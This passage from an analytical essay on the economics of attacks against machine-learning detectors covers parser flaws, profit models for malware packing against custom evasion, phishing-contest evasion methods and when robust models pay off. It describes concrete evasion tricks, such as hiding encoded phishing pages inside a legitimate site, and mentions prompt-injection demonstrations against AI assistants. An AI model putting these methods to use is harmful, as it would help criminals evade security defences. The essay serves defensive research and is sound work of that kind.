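Xiao and colleagues also warned about model files. Developers often use models that strangers have trained, and a bug in the code that reads the file could help an attacker hide a malformed model. Some file formats can contain code that runs when someone loads the model, so an attacker using them needs no bug. Flaws in the surrounding software continue to appear. The disclosures that Trail of Bits lists for 2025 include a denial-of-service flaw in the Python version of protobuf, a data format that frameworks use to represent models, and memory corruption in Nvidia's Triton Inference Server, which runs models for other applications. A denial-of-service flaw can stop a service from working, and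 memory corruption can sometimes give an attacker control of it.

### What an assessment from the inside found

Each of these experiments targeted one library or one step. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) drew on a broader test for *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*. Most of them worked at Microsoft Research, and their team had full access to deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users. They don't name the product or say how many flaws they found, so outsiders can't check their conclusions, but few published accounts come from people with so much access.

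The flaws often lay in the code that combined the answers of several models. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, the next had to process data it wasn't designed for, and its odd behaviour could give an attacker clues about the system. Making each model more accurate didn't remove such flaws. Evtimov and colleagues concluded that unsophisticated attacks were more likely than adversarial examples and just as hard to defend against. The checks meant to keep out invalid inputs were less robust than the models they protected, partly because it is often unclear what counts as invalid. For instance, a driving system should probably ignore a stop sign projected onto the road, but the usual training data don't distinguish projected signs from real ones.

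Even attackers who knew every component and all the model's weights rarely succeeded on their first attempt, so Evtimov and colleagues recommend that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs. This would do little against an attack like the one in *Summoning Demons*, where the attacker does the trial and error on their own copy of the software.

### Easier to patch than a model?

Looking at this code first is practical because a bug is in a specific place and can be fixed there. One of the flaws that Stevens and colleagues reported was in libarchive, a library for reading archives that Linux and macOS include. Its maintainers released a corrected version in 2016, and anyone who installed it was safe from that flaw. A model's blind spots can't be located in the same way, so although developers can retrain it on the attacks they know about, attackers can look for new ones. Updating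 a model also takes longer. Evtimov and colleagues saw systems that had to run old and new versions side by side until there was enough data from the new one, which left known weaknesses open for long periods. They recommend leaving the model alone and putting separate defences in front of it that engineers can replace quickly.

But a flaw that someone can patch may stay unpatched. In 2016, maintainers labelled many of the bugs that only distorted a model's answers "WONTFIX", and none of these got a CVE entry, although bugs that allowed a crash or a takeover did. It was also unclear who should fix the bugs, since application developers may not feel responsible for a library they use. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, studied 3,049 vulnerabilities and concluded that flaws are harder to find and fix in deep-learning systems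 than traditional practice would suggest. One reason flaws are hard to find, which Xiao and colleagues had noticed earlier, is that fuzzers look for inputs that take a new path through the code, but almost every picture takes the same path through a neural network.

Parser disagreements are also awkward because neither program has to be wrong. A mail provider would have to read each archive exactly as the recipient's software will, without knowing which software that is. It could reject every ambiguous archive, but it would then block some legitimate ones. New flaws also keep turning up in archive software. A white paper by Alpha-Omega (2025), a project that supports open-source security, covers ten CVE entries, seven of them from 2025 and the oldest from 2007. The Zombie ZIP trick resembles a flaw in an ESET antivirus product with a CVE number from 2004.

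### Have criminals used these flaws?

There is little public evidence of malicious use. When TU Braunschweig (2020) announced the work on image scaling, Konrad Rieck, who led the research group, said that nobody had reported a real attack. Since then, people have connected AI assistants to their calendars and email, which gives attackers much more to gain. Still, the attacks on Gemini and Genspark were demonstrations by a security company, and researchers found the bugs in OpenCV, Malheur and the mail scanners. A victim would have trouble noticing an image-scaling attack, because the harmful picture exists only briefly inside the system, after scaling.

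Archives are the most likely exception, since heise online presents its guide to ZIP tricks as a guide to malware. Packing exploits the same gap and is far better documented. Criminals can buy it from a crypting service without finding a software bug.

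## What does an attack cost, and when does it pay?

A criminal who can buy packing has little reason to pay for a better evasion method unless it brings in more than it costs. In most mass campaigns it probably doesn't, because sending more files is cheaper than making each file harder to catch. A better method can be worth its cost to an attacker with a few very valuable targets, or to a seller who can divide the cost among many customers.

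### Expected profit

Suppose the owner of the password stealer sends out $m$ files a day for $T$ days, until defenders recognise the disguise and block it. The expected profit is

$$\Pi = N\,(a\,s\,R - k) - F - x\,X, \qquad \text{where } N = m\,T \text{ and } F = w\,L + B + Q$$

$N$ is the number of files sent. Each has a chance $a$ of getting past the detector and then a chance $s$ of earning anything, since somebody still has to open it. A successful theft brings in $R$, and sending a file costs $k$. The cost of preparing the disguise, $F$, consists of $L$ days of labour at a daily wage $w$, bought tools and services $B$, and queries $Q$. The last term is the risk of exposure, where $x$ is the chance that someone identifies the attacker and $X$ is the resulting loss.

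$R$ is the attacker's income, which can differ greatly from the victim's loss. In an example from Apruzzese and colleagues, a company that refuses to pay a ransom and rebuilds its computers has a large loss, while the attacker earns nothing.

Gradients help an attacker mainly by raising $a$. In terms of the formula, Konstantin Berlin of Sophos argued in 2022 that most of $F$ is the labour of building a varied attack tool rather than the optimisation, and he expected $T$ to be only a few hours. Battista Biggio replied that this depends on which changes the attacker makes. Adding a section to a program, for instance, is legitimate, so a defender can't block every program with an extra one.

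### A bought wrapper or a custom attack?

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The criminal sends 10,000 files a day for 30 days, at $0.002 a file. They can buy a new wrapper every two days for $100, which gets 30% of the files past the detector. Or they can build a custom tool that optimises each file against the detector. The tool takes 80 days to build at $250 a day, gets 90% of the files through, and works for the whole month. Each file that gets through has a 0.5% chance of yielding passwords worth $10. The comparison leaves out the risk of exposure because it is the same for both options.

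| | Bought packing | Custom attack |
|---|---|---|
| Files sent | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Files past the detector | 90,000 | 270,000 |
| Successful thefts | 450 | 1,350 |
| Income | $4,500 | $13,500 |
| Cost of sending | $600 | $600 |
| Cost of the disguise | $1,500 | $20,000 |
| Profit | $2,400 | −$7,100 |

The custom attack triples the income and still loses money. It becomes the better choice when the extra income exceeds the extra cost:

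$$N\,s\,R\,(a_2 - a_1) > F_2 - F_1$$

Subscript 1 stands for packing and subscript 2 for the custom attack. The custom attack adds 900 thefts for an extra $18,500, so it is more profitable than packing only when a theft is worth more than about $21. At $10 a theft, it is more profitable only above about 617,000 files a month, roughly twice the number in the table.

Even these thresholds are too favourable to the custom attack, because they assume that both options send the same number of files. A criminal with enough addresses could send 900,000 packed files and get the same 1,350 thefts for an extra $1,200. Compared with this, the custom attack pays only above about 4.6 million files a month. The custom attack is more attractive if addresses are scarce, or if a larger mailing would get the wrapper blocked sooner.

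The result also depends heavily on how hard the changes are to block, which was disputed on Twitter. If defenders recognise the custom tool every three days and each rewrite costs $5,000, nine rewrites bring the month's cost to $65,000. With 300,000 files, a theft would then have to be worth about $71. If Biggio is right that the changes are hard to block, that threshold stays near $21.

### From cheap changes to work-averse attackers

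Lowd and Meek had already included a cost in the attacker's problem in 2005, although it covered only part of the formula. Their attacker looks for the change that gets a message past the filter with the lowest total penalty. The penalties represent lost value, since a spam email with its sales pitch rewritten may sell less, which would lower $s$ or $R$ in the formula. They proved that an attacker facing a linear classifier can efficiently get as close to the minimum penalty as desired if the features are continuous. If the features are yes-or-no and have equal penalties, the attacker can find a change with at most twice the minimum penalty.

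"Efficiently" describes only how the number of queries grows, so an efficient attack can still need more queries than a criminal could afford. Lowd and Meek showed that attackers can find low-cost evasions, but not that the proceeds would exceed the cost of finding them.

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research tried to explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year despite weak security. They argued that an attack on a large population has to be profitable on average, so one that easily succeeds against a particular person can still lose money overall. In one of their examples, a bank customer uses a dog's name as a password. An attacker who knows the name can empty the account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the accounts are worth.

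This argument is most convincing when every victim requires new labour, as with the dogs. It applies less well to an evasion tool, because disguising another file costs almost nothing once the tool exists. The main deterrent is then the fixed cost $F$. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) uses a similar toy model to explain the methods criminals choose. Unless they have particular high-profit targets in mind, criminals need many victims to recover the cost of development, so they look for weaknesses that many victims share and make money in generic ways, such as ransomware.

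Luca Allodi, Fabio Massacci and Julian Williams studied attackers' fixed costs in *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model* (2017). In their model, an attacker can write an exploit for a newly discovered software flaw or keep using an old exploit, and will keep the old one while enough computers remain vulnerable to it. From this they predicted that mass attackers would usually exploit only one flaw per version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. They tested the predictions on Symantec's records of attacks against more than a million computers, found support for the model, and concluded that mass attackers' fixed costs are substantial.

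This is some of the best evidence that criminals avoid unnecessary work. But it concerns software flaws, not classifiers, and the records include only attacks for which Symantec had a signature. Attackers who had put work into something new were more likely to be missing from the data, so the attackers who were recorded may have made less effort than attackers in general.

### Queries are a poor price

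Research papers usually measure only a small part of $F$. Apruzzese and colleagues found that 57% of the 88 papers they reviewed tried to measure the cost of an attack or defence in some way, while 27% didn't mention cost at all. They single out three that gave a figure in money, which covered equipment or queries but not labour. One used light from commercial projectors to fool object detectors, and some of the projectors sold for a few hundred dollars. The other two gave a few dollars as the price of the queries needed to copy a model.

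The 2021 phishing contest, which rewarded teams for using fewer queries, shows that a query count can be misleading. The contest ran for 42 days, and Apruzzese and colleagues got the submission dates from the organisers.

| Final place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3 | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

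The two winners were the last to finish. The third-placed contestant, working alone, had evaded every detector a month earlier. If the winners worked for the entire contest, they worked 84 person-days to his 12 and used 288 fewer queries. At the example's wage of $250 a day, the 72 extra person-days would have cost them $62.50 for each query saved.

Elapsed time isn't a good measure of labour either. The winners wrote that when they started working, they noticed the leader's score of 343 queries, which didn't exist until day 41. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt this account because the team had already made a submission on day 31. The winners' actual labour could be anywhere between a day or two and 84 person-days. Later teams also knew from the public leaderboard that a perfect score was possible and how many queries they had to beat, so part of the winners' efficiency came from other people's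 work.

CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021), the organisers' account, describes two methods that were in effect packers for web pages. Ryan Reeves, who came third, tried popular websites until he found one, Adobe's home page, that passed all seven detectors. He then hid each phishing page inside it as encoded text, which a script decoded when a browser opened the page. The winners, from the security company Kaspersky, also encoded the pages, and added passages from the Bible to make the distribution of characters look more natural.

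CUJO AI's own testers needed about 5,000 queries for a perfect score, even though they knew something about how the detectors worked. The ninth-place team sent 110,222 queries and earned 3 points out of 70. At the subscription price of the testing service Scan4You, its queries would have cost about $33, and the fourth team's 9,982 queries about $3. For a criminal with such access, the fourth team's automated attack may well have been the cheapest of the four, even though it used 31 times as many queries as the winners did.

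### Queries that set off an alarm

Queries can be expensive if the system reacts to them. An attack that looks for a classifier's boundary has to cross it again and again, and each time it lands on the wrong side, it submits something the classifier recognises as bad. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that these flagged queries cost more than the others because they can lead to throttling or a suspended account. The cost of queries then has two parts:

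$$Q = c_f\,q_f + c_u\,q_u$$

The attacker sends $q_f$ flagged queries at a cost of $c_f$ each and $q_u$ unflagged ones at $c_u$ each. Debenedetti and colleagues think existing attacks that use only a model's verdicts would probably fail against a real security system, because they produce so many flagged queries. The researchers redesigned these attacks and reduced the flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, though some of the new versions needed far more queries in total.

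*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that this ignores the cost of unflagged queries, of which there can be millions for every hundred flagged ones. Suppose an ordinary attack needs 500 flagged and 500 unflagged queries, while a quieter one needs 100 flagged and two million unflagged. The quieter attack is cheaper only if a flagged query costs more than about 5,000 times as much as an unflagged one. That might be true if the attacker loses a carefully built account with each flagged query and unflagged queries are nearly free, but not if the service charges for every query.

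Even the quieter attacks may alert defenders. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) points out that a few hundred bad queries are enough. How much this matters depends on where the attacker sends them. On Facebook, a spammer can lose an account over a flagged post. Scan4You's customers tested their files privately, and a detected file cost them no more than one that passed.

### Ranking attacks by the access they need

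In *SpacePhish*, Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) tried to compare attacks on phishing detectors by cost as well as effect. They sorted attacks by where the attacker makes the change. Anyone can alter their own web page, but tuning the alteration to the detector's exact thresholds takes research or many queries. Changing the features as the detector extracts them requires breaking into the detector, and changing them just before they reach the model requires even deeper access.

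The attacks that take the least effort shorten the page's address with a public link-shortening service, or add invisible links to make the page appear to have more content of its own. They need about a dozen lines of code and no queries, and the attacker never learns whether they worked. The researchers built 18 detectors from two datasets, three learning algorithms and three sets of features, tested 12 attacks on each, and repeated everything 50 times with different samples.

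The effect of low-effort changes varied widely. Among the detectors that used all the features, these changes reduced the detection rate of the simplest model on one dataset from 86% to 36% and that of the two better ones from nearly 95% to about 80%. On the other dataset, one of these detectors, a random forest, showed no statistically significant loss. Some changes made pages easier to detect. A detector that looked only at web addresses caught 56% of the original pages and about 84% of the altered ones, because the attacker was guessing and sometimes made a page look more suspicious.

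*SpacePhish* summarises the significant losses as 3–10%. Even small losses matter because a phisher's income depends on the pages that get through. If a detector catches 95% of phishing pages, a loss of five percentage points doubles the share that passes, at almost no cost to the phisher. A drop from 95% to 80% quadruples that share.

Attacks from inside the detector were usually more damaging. *Multi-SpacePhish* (Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti, 2023) later combined changes at several stages and reduced one detection rate from 95% to zero. But it is hard to see why an attacker would do this, since someone who has broken into the computer where the detector runs can often steal the passwords there without a phishing page.

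The ranking orders attacks by access and doesn't give their costs, so it can't supply values for $F$. Access is also an imperfect guide to cost. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan consider it unlikely that phishers would reverse-engineer a detector, and mention that in 2016 Bin Liang and co-workers needed more than 24 hours of constant queries to crack the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser. But a day of automated queries is cheap, and the result would apply to everyone who used the same filter. Better reasons for doubt are that the attack requires skilled labour before the queries start and that Google could retrain the model and undo the work.

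### States, targeted intruders and sellers

The formula fits a mass campaign best. For an intruder with a single target, $N$ is 1, and a failed attempt may alert the victim and rule out a second. *SpacePhish* cites a success rate of barely 10% for phishing aimed at particular people. With $s$ at 10% and the earlier figures for the two disguises, the custom attack raises the chance of success by six percentage points and costs an extra $19,900. It pays if the target is worth more than about $330,000, which a bank or a large company could easily be.

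A gradient-based attack still may not be the intruder's best choice. A stolen password may work without any malware, and a person who studies the target for a few weeks may find an easier way in. High rewards justify spending more on an attack, but an intruder has reason to spend that money on gradient-based methods only if no other method offers a better return.

The formula is harder to apply to a state because the reward may be intelligence or sabotage, which has no market price. A state may also worry less about arrest than about revealing a technique it wants to use again. A dollar threshold therefore can't predict whether a state will use such an attack, but the formula can still help compare two ways of reaching the same goal, since even a state's specialists can't work on everything at once. Apruzzese and colleagues make a similar point and suggest that researchers who assume an attacker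 with a country's resources should say so.

The most serious problem for the view that computed attacks are too expensive for ordinary criminals is that a seller can spread the cost of a tool across many customers, who don't need to understand machine learning. In the example, the custom tool costs $20,000 to build. Fourteen customers paying $1,500 a month, the amount they already spend on wrappers, would cover that, and each would earn $11,400 instead of $2,400. Even if the tool had to be rewritten every three days, 44 customers would be enough.

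The crypting trade already works this way, so a computed attack could reach ordinary criminals as a feature of a service they already buy. Spreading the tool's cost over more customers may also shorten its useful life, because more customers send out more files, which gives analysts more material in which to find a pattern they share. One such discovery can then block every customer's files.

Attackers can also save development work by copying one another. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) studied players who attacked each other with prompt injections. Among players who attacked someone in the week after receiving an attack, those on whom it had worked were 31.2 percentage points more likely to reuse its text. Players who were already active did most of the copying. Only six of 3,244 attackers used a received text in their first attack, although only 77 had received one by then. A malware disguise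 is harder to copy than a text because the captured file contains the finished disguise but not the tool that made it.

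## When is a robust model worth its price, and what should research study?

A robust model keeps its accuracy when an attacker alters the inputs, but it usually costs more to train than an ordinary model and makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. It is worth using if attacks are common or damaging enough and the model stops many of them. Most companies probably don't meet these conditions today, but some antivirus makers, banks and governments may. These conditions don't determine what researchers should study, because research could reduce the drawbacks of robust models.

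### The break-even point

Raff and colleagues compare what the errors of the two models cost. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $z$ the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and $p$ the share of all inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model is wrong about attacks only as often as about ordinary inputs. The two models then cost the same when

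$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p \;=\; c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a\,p\,(1-A+z)$$

The left side is the cost of the ordinary model's errors, including all the attacks, and the right side is the cost of the robust model's errors. Cancelling what the two sides share leaves

$$c_a\,p\,(A-z) = c_n(1-p)\,z$$

The robust model's savings on attacks now stand on the left, and its extra errors on ordinary inputs on the right. With $r = c_a/c_n$, the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting is

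$$z = \frac{r\,p\,A}{1-p+r\,p}$$

(The paper's own simplified equations contain two slips, a missing $z$ and a minus sign that should be a plus, so this derivation starts from its first equation.) For an ordinary model with 95% accuracy, the formula gives:

| Cost of an attack relative to an ordinary error ($r$) | Share of inputs that are attacks ($p$) | Largest acceptable loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
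| 1 | 1% | 0.95 points |
| 100 | 1% | 47.7 points |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.94 points |

The actual loss can be much larger than one point. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) cites two robust models for small colour pictures that lost 7.9 and 5.6 points. With losses that large, a robust model is worth using only in the middle row. The first and last rows are almost the same because, when attacks are rare, the result depends mainly on the product of $r$ and $p$. A company rarely knows either value well.

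The cost ratio can be very high. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan that a model wrongly approves. An honest borrower may return the money, voluntarily or by court order, but a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. The ratio also depends on who pays. Apruzzese and colleagues note that a company selling malware detectors may lose very little when its product misses ransomware, because its contract or insurance covers the damage, while the customer pays the ransom. The seller, who chooses the model, may therefore have less reason to make it robust than the customer would like, unless failures drive customers away.

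### Adding the cost of training

Suppose robust training costs an extra $D$, and the model makes $N$ predictions before its developers have to train it again. The robust model pays if

$$N\,c_n\,\big[\,r\,p\,(A-z) - (1-p)\,z\,\big] > D$$

Using the last row of the table, and assuming an ordinary error costs 10 cents, a robust model that gives up half a point of accuracy saves about $4,450 over ten million predictions. According to Raff and colleagues, training an ordinary model can cost from $40 to $100,000, and robust training can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing. For a $40 model, a hundredfold increase adds $3,960, which is just worth paying. A thousandfold increase adds almost $40,000, and recovering that would take about 90 million predictions.

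Robustness may not always be so expensive. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis (Meyers, 2025), reports that cheap, low-precision hardware can improve robustness without loss of accuracy. If this worked for a company's own model, both $D$ and $z$ would shrink. But the thesis also finds that attackers can often compute adversarial examples quickly enough to have an advantage over defenders who retrain against them.

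### Attacks that fail and defences that leak

Both of the assumptions about success rates favour the robust model. Real attacks on ordinary models often fail, and robust models are usually wrong about attacks far more often than about ordinary inputs. If attacks fool the ordinary model at a rate $s_o$ and the robust one at a rate $s_r$, the break-even point becomes

$$z = \frac{r\,p\,(s_o - s_r)}{1-p}$$

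The difference in attack success can be small. In Li and colleagues' tests on Windows malware, training on the MalGuise attack reduced its success rate from 13% to 5.1%, a difference of 7.9 points. With a difference of that size, $r = 100$ and $p = 0.01\%$, the acceptable loss of accuracy falls from 0.94 points to 0.08.

Samsinger and colleagues made a similar comparison for the picture classifier that lost 7.9 points. Counting all errors as equally bad, they found the ordinary model better unless more than about 17% of inputs were attacks. Under Raff and colleagues' assumptions, that threshold would have been 8%. But the threshold is very sensitive to how much worse a successful attack is than an ordinary error. If it is 100 times worse, the 17% drops to about 0.2%.

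### Attackers who respond to the defence

The formula also treats $p$ as fixed, although attackers may choose their targets by how weak the defence is. Samsinger and colleagues model this as a game in which the defender picks an ordinary or a robust model, and the attacker decides whether to attack. An attack costs $k$ to compute, earns $G$ if it succeeds and loses $L$ if it fails. It is worth making when its success rate is higher than

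$$\mu = \frac{k+L}{G+L}$$

If an attack takes little effort to compute and failure has no consequences, $\mu$ is close to zero and a rational attacker always attacks. The share $p$ is then the largest share of inputs the attacker can control. If this is below the break-even point, the defender should keep the ordinary model even though the attacker uses every opportunity. Treating $p$ as fixed does no harm in this case. Samsinger and colleagues suspect that the attacker's maximum share matters more in practice than anything else in the game.

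The result is different when an attack is profitable against the ordinary model but not against the robust one. Suppose attacks fool the ordinary model 95% of the time and the robust one 55% of the time, and an attacker pays $7.50 to try to earn $10. An attack is then profitable only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time. If the defender always used the ordinary model, the attacker would always attack, and if the defender always used the robust one, the attacker would stop. The only stable outcome is for the defender to choose between the models at random, using each half the time, so that the attacker breaks even. The attacker, in turn, attacks just often enough that the defender does equally well with either model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) also concludes that the defender has to randomise, and that the attacker should imitate normal behaviour where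 this gives the highest payoff.

Few criminals calculate as precisely as the game assumes, but it shows why a low attack rate is hard to interpret. Attacks may be rare because a company's robust model deters them, in which case replacing it with a cheaper one would be a mistake. If the company has an ordinary model, they may be rare because criminals already get in by other means.

The game also leaves out the point at which most attackers are deterred, when they decide whether to study the target and build a tool. It assumes that they have already paid the cost of both, whether or not they go on to attack. As the previous section showed, this fixed cost is a large part of why computed attacks are unprofitable for ordinary criminals. The claim that a rational attacker will nearly always attack therefore applies only to those who already have the tool.

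### Nine kinds of attack

Raff and colleagues estimate $p$, $z$, $r$ and the training cost for nine combinations of attack and attacker knowledge, and rate each for an average company. The estimates are rough labels such as "low" or "large", based on the researchers' own judgement.

| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
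| Inversion and model stealing | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

They call an attack unrealistic if it is unlikely to happen without negligence, and impractical if the attacker would have to spend too much to get the necessary information. Inversion, which extracts private information from a model, is solvable because it has good remedies other than a robust model. One is differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide the influence of any single record. Only black-box and grey-box evasion count as realistic, meaning that an attack could succeed and do measurable harm.

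White-box attacks get a low rating because someone with that much access usually has an easier option. An intruder who wants to change a cancer diagnosis can edit the patient's record instead of computing a change to the scan, and a malware author can use a packer. Raff and colleagues also expect grey-box attackers to do much worse than white-box ones. They cite experiments by Richards and colleagues, including Raff, in which transfer attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks.

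The table fits poorly with their own case studies. The clearest case for a robust model in their audit is the attack on the Cylance antivirus product, which they classify as white-box evasion, a category the table rates as impractical. They explain elsewhere that robust models help most when attackers can take a product apart at home, or when a break-in has already exposed the model. For the evasion attacks rated realistic, they mostly recommend trying cheaper measures first. A company should therefore find out how outsiders might obtain its model before relying on ratings meant for an average company. These ratings would have misled Google about the model that chooses Gmail's scanners, because anyone could download its weights.

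### Cheaper protection

Most of the alternatives Raff and colleagues suggest for evasion are ways to lower $p$. A company can require users to register with a credit card, add rules written by people, or retrain the model every few months so that old attacks stop working. These measures have drawbacks and don't suit every product. Criminals can register with stolen credit cards, and an antivirus company can't keep them from installing its software. Retraining can make old gradients useless, but in McFadden and colleagues' tests on Android malware, it did little against an attacker who could get new verdicts.

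They also recommend that every company have experts check a random sample of its model's predictions. This puts an upper limit on $p$, provided the experts can recognise an attack. If they check $n$ predictions and find no attacks, the company can be 95% confident that $p$ is below about $3/n$. To show that attacks make up less than 0.01% of inputs, as in the last row of the first table, they would have to check about 30,000 predictions and find no attacks.

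Other measures protect the training data. A cryptographic signature on each example and its label reveals later tampering, and the company can restore an older copy. If the company keeps an archive offline and uses a marked copy for daily work, stolen data is easier to trace.

### Who should buy robustness now?

Raff and colleagues recommend robust models for governments, banks and successful suppliers whose models other companies build into their products. These organisations should first list their models and the plausible attacks on each, then make the most exposed models robust. A defence designed for one problem can be much cheaper than a general one, and the paper cites earlier work by Raff and co-workers on images and malware as examples.

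In the toy classifier, such a defence could set the weight for common text strings to zero instead of −0.5, so that adding strings no longer helps an attacker. But the classifier would then block a harmless program with the memory call, an encrypted block and five such strings, because its score would rise from 1 to 3.5. The change also wouldn't help against packing, since the packed password stealer would still score 1.5 and pass.

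Raff and colleagues want every company to include robustness in its long-term plans, because computed attacks may eventually become the easiest way in as ordinary security improves.

### What Apruzzese and colleagues ask of researchers

Apruzzese and colleagues draw four "positions" from the gap between research and practice. They want every threat model to state what the attacker knows and can do for each part of the ML system, including the preprocessing, and to include the costs to both attacker and defender. A researcher would compare the attacker's costs and benefits to estimate how likely an attack is, combine this with the damage to get the risk, and only then ask whether a defence is worth its cost. Costs should include people's time, which researchers could estimate imperfectly from the history of changes to an attack's source code.

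The other two positions concern how researchers work. One is that companies and academics should cooperate, for example through bug bounties or diagrams of real systems like the one Meta contributed. The other is that researchers should publish their code, and readers should treat any mistakes in it as something to learn from. Only 51% of the 88 reviewed papers had released their code. The evaluation platform DeepSec released its code, which helped others find flaws in its results.

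Apruzzese and colleagues consider it proper for worst-case research to assume an attacker who knows everything, but they object to treating the result as a guide to what a company should fix first.

### Are defences against limited attackers worth publishing?

Only 24 of the 88 papers were about defences, and most of these assumed attackers with perfect knowledge. Apruzzese and colleagues think it is unfair to reject a paper just because it assumes a less knowledgeable attacker, if such an attacker is likely. A reviewer of their paper warned that it is reasonable to design a defence for attackers who can only send queries, but unreasonable to rely on those attackers not knowing what the defence does.

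They accepted the distinction, which answers much of the worry about security through obscurity. Google's new defence for Gmail passes the reviewer's test because only its key has to stay secret. A detector fails the test if it is safe only until someone learns that it counts text strings. A defence that relies on a query limit can fall between the two if attackers could get around the limit by using more accounts. For such a defence, researchers could report how many accounts an attacker would need and what they would cost.

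Apruzzese and colleagues also see value in publishing attacks that fail. When weak attackers fail in a test, a company can learn something about the attackers it is most likely to face. However, they warn against modelling an unrealistic attacker who knows almost nothing but uses a very sophisticated method when a simple one would do.

### Basic science, or preparation for later?

Robust models may be worth studying even if no company should use one today. Raff and colleagues defend the research as basic science, because a model's failure after a trivial change raises the question of what it has learned. They add that such work is not, by its nature, a good way to improve deployed systems, and they want separate benchmarks with realistic threat models for that purpose.

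The practical argument for starting early is that defences take years to develop, whereas a seller of attack tools could supply many criminals at once. In terms of the formula, researchers are trying to reduce $z$ and $D$ before $p$ rises. The strength of this argument depends on whether their research produces defences that work. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue that badly chosen goals have held the field back for a decade, because researchers improved their scores without rigorous, standardised tests and most of the resulting defences turned out to be flawed. They warn that research on language-model robustness risks repeating this pattern.

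Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that incentives lead researchers to study attacks more than defences. An attack paper has to break only one system under favourable conditions, while a defence has to survive every attack that reviewers can think of. Zhang counted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. The imbalance was greater at security conferences and journals (189 to 90) than at AI ones (332 to 297). These figures depend heavily on the choice of reviews, since one about black-box attacks cited 34 times as many attack papers as defence papers. Zhang also discusses an opposing view that the field may need more attack papers if it doesn't yet understand the threats.

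Defence papers should make narrower claims, specifying which attackers a defence stops and how much it raises their costs. Reviewers could then test those claims as strictly as they do now. Lowering review standards to publish more defence papers would not help companies, since many published defences have failed against attacks designed for them.

### Has published work changed?

Several recent studies do what the critics asked for. *DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025) tests adversarial training on three image tasks against transfer attacks in which the attacker's training data, model design and class balance may differ from the defender's. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) is a similar benchmark for software that recognises faked images or videos. *FRAME* (2025) proposes a way to assess the risk that attacks on machine learning pose to a particular system. Nasr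 and colleagues' test of Gmail involved the kind of cooperation Apruzzese and colleagues had in mind.

There are also signs that Apruzzese and colleagues have influenced other researchers. The 2023 preprint by Raff and colleagues called itself the first work of its kind, while the version published in October 2025 credits Apruzzese and colleagues with showing the gap between research and practice. However, the published version also says that researchers still lack both ready-made benchmarks for studying whole systems and suitable places to publish such work.

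A review of a neighbouring field suggests many papers are still vague about threats. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (2025), whose current version covers publications from January 2021 to June 2026, looks at security uses of generative adversarial networks, pairs of neural networks that improve by competing with each other. The main threat was general or unspecified in 67.8% of all the publications and in 89.5% of the 200 on detecting attacks or anomalies. These figures are only indirect evidence about the dispute, because "adversarial" here refers to how the networks learn, and many of the studies may not concern attacks on models at all.

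The most useful comparison would be to repeat the count by Apruzzese and colleagues, whose sample of 88 papers ends in 2021. Attention to cost was already increasing between 2019 and 2021, before they published their criticism, so a higher share of papers considering cost today would not by itself show that the criticism caused the increase. The recent examples show that realistic studies are possible and that some get published, but not how common they have become.

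## Will AI put sophisticated attacks within ordinary attackers' reach?

Raff and colleagues expect computed attacks to matter more once ordinary break-ins become harder, but AI might make them matter sooner. The usual argument is that sophisticated attacks are rare because they require expensive expertise, and that they will spread because AI now supplies that expertise cheaply.

There is growing evidence that AI makes expertise easier to obtain, but it is less clear that a lack of expertise is what made these attacks rare. Criminals may avoid them because packing a file works well enough, and AI makes packing, rewriting and testing easier too. Their choice would then depend on how the effort and results of a computed attack compare with those of a simpler one. So far, both experiments and reported crimes suggest that AI is mostly making ordinary methods faster and better.

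### When cheaper expertise changes the choice

In the earlier cost example, bought packing cost $1,500 a month and got 30% of 300,000 files past the detector. A custom attack cost $20,000 and got 90% past. Suppose AI reduces both costs to a fraction $c$ of what they were. The custom attack is then more profitable if

$$N\,s\,R\,(a_2 - a_1) > c\,(F_2 - F_1)$$

In the example, the left side is $9,000 and the right side is $18,500 times $c$, so the custom attack is the better choice once $c$ falls below about 49%, which means cutting both costs by slightly more than half. This can happen even though packing also gets cheaper, because the criminal compares dollars, and the gap in dollars shrinks as both prices fall.

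The objection is stronger if criminals can match the custom attack's income by sending three times as many packed files, for an extra $1,200. AI would then have to cut both costs more than fifteenfold for the custom attack to be more profitable. AI may also make packing more effective. If AI-written wrappers got 60% of files through, the custom attack's extra income would halve, and costs would have to fall about fourfold even if the number of files stayed the same. If wrappers got through as often as computed attacks, criminals would have no reason to compute attacks, even if doing so were free.

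A computed attack also needs more than expertise. An AI system can help an attacker collect data and train a substitute model, but it can't supply the verdicts of a detector that outsiders never see.

### Can agents do an expert's work?

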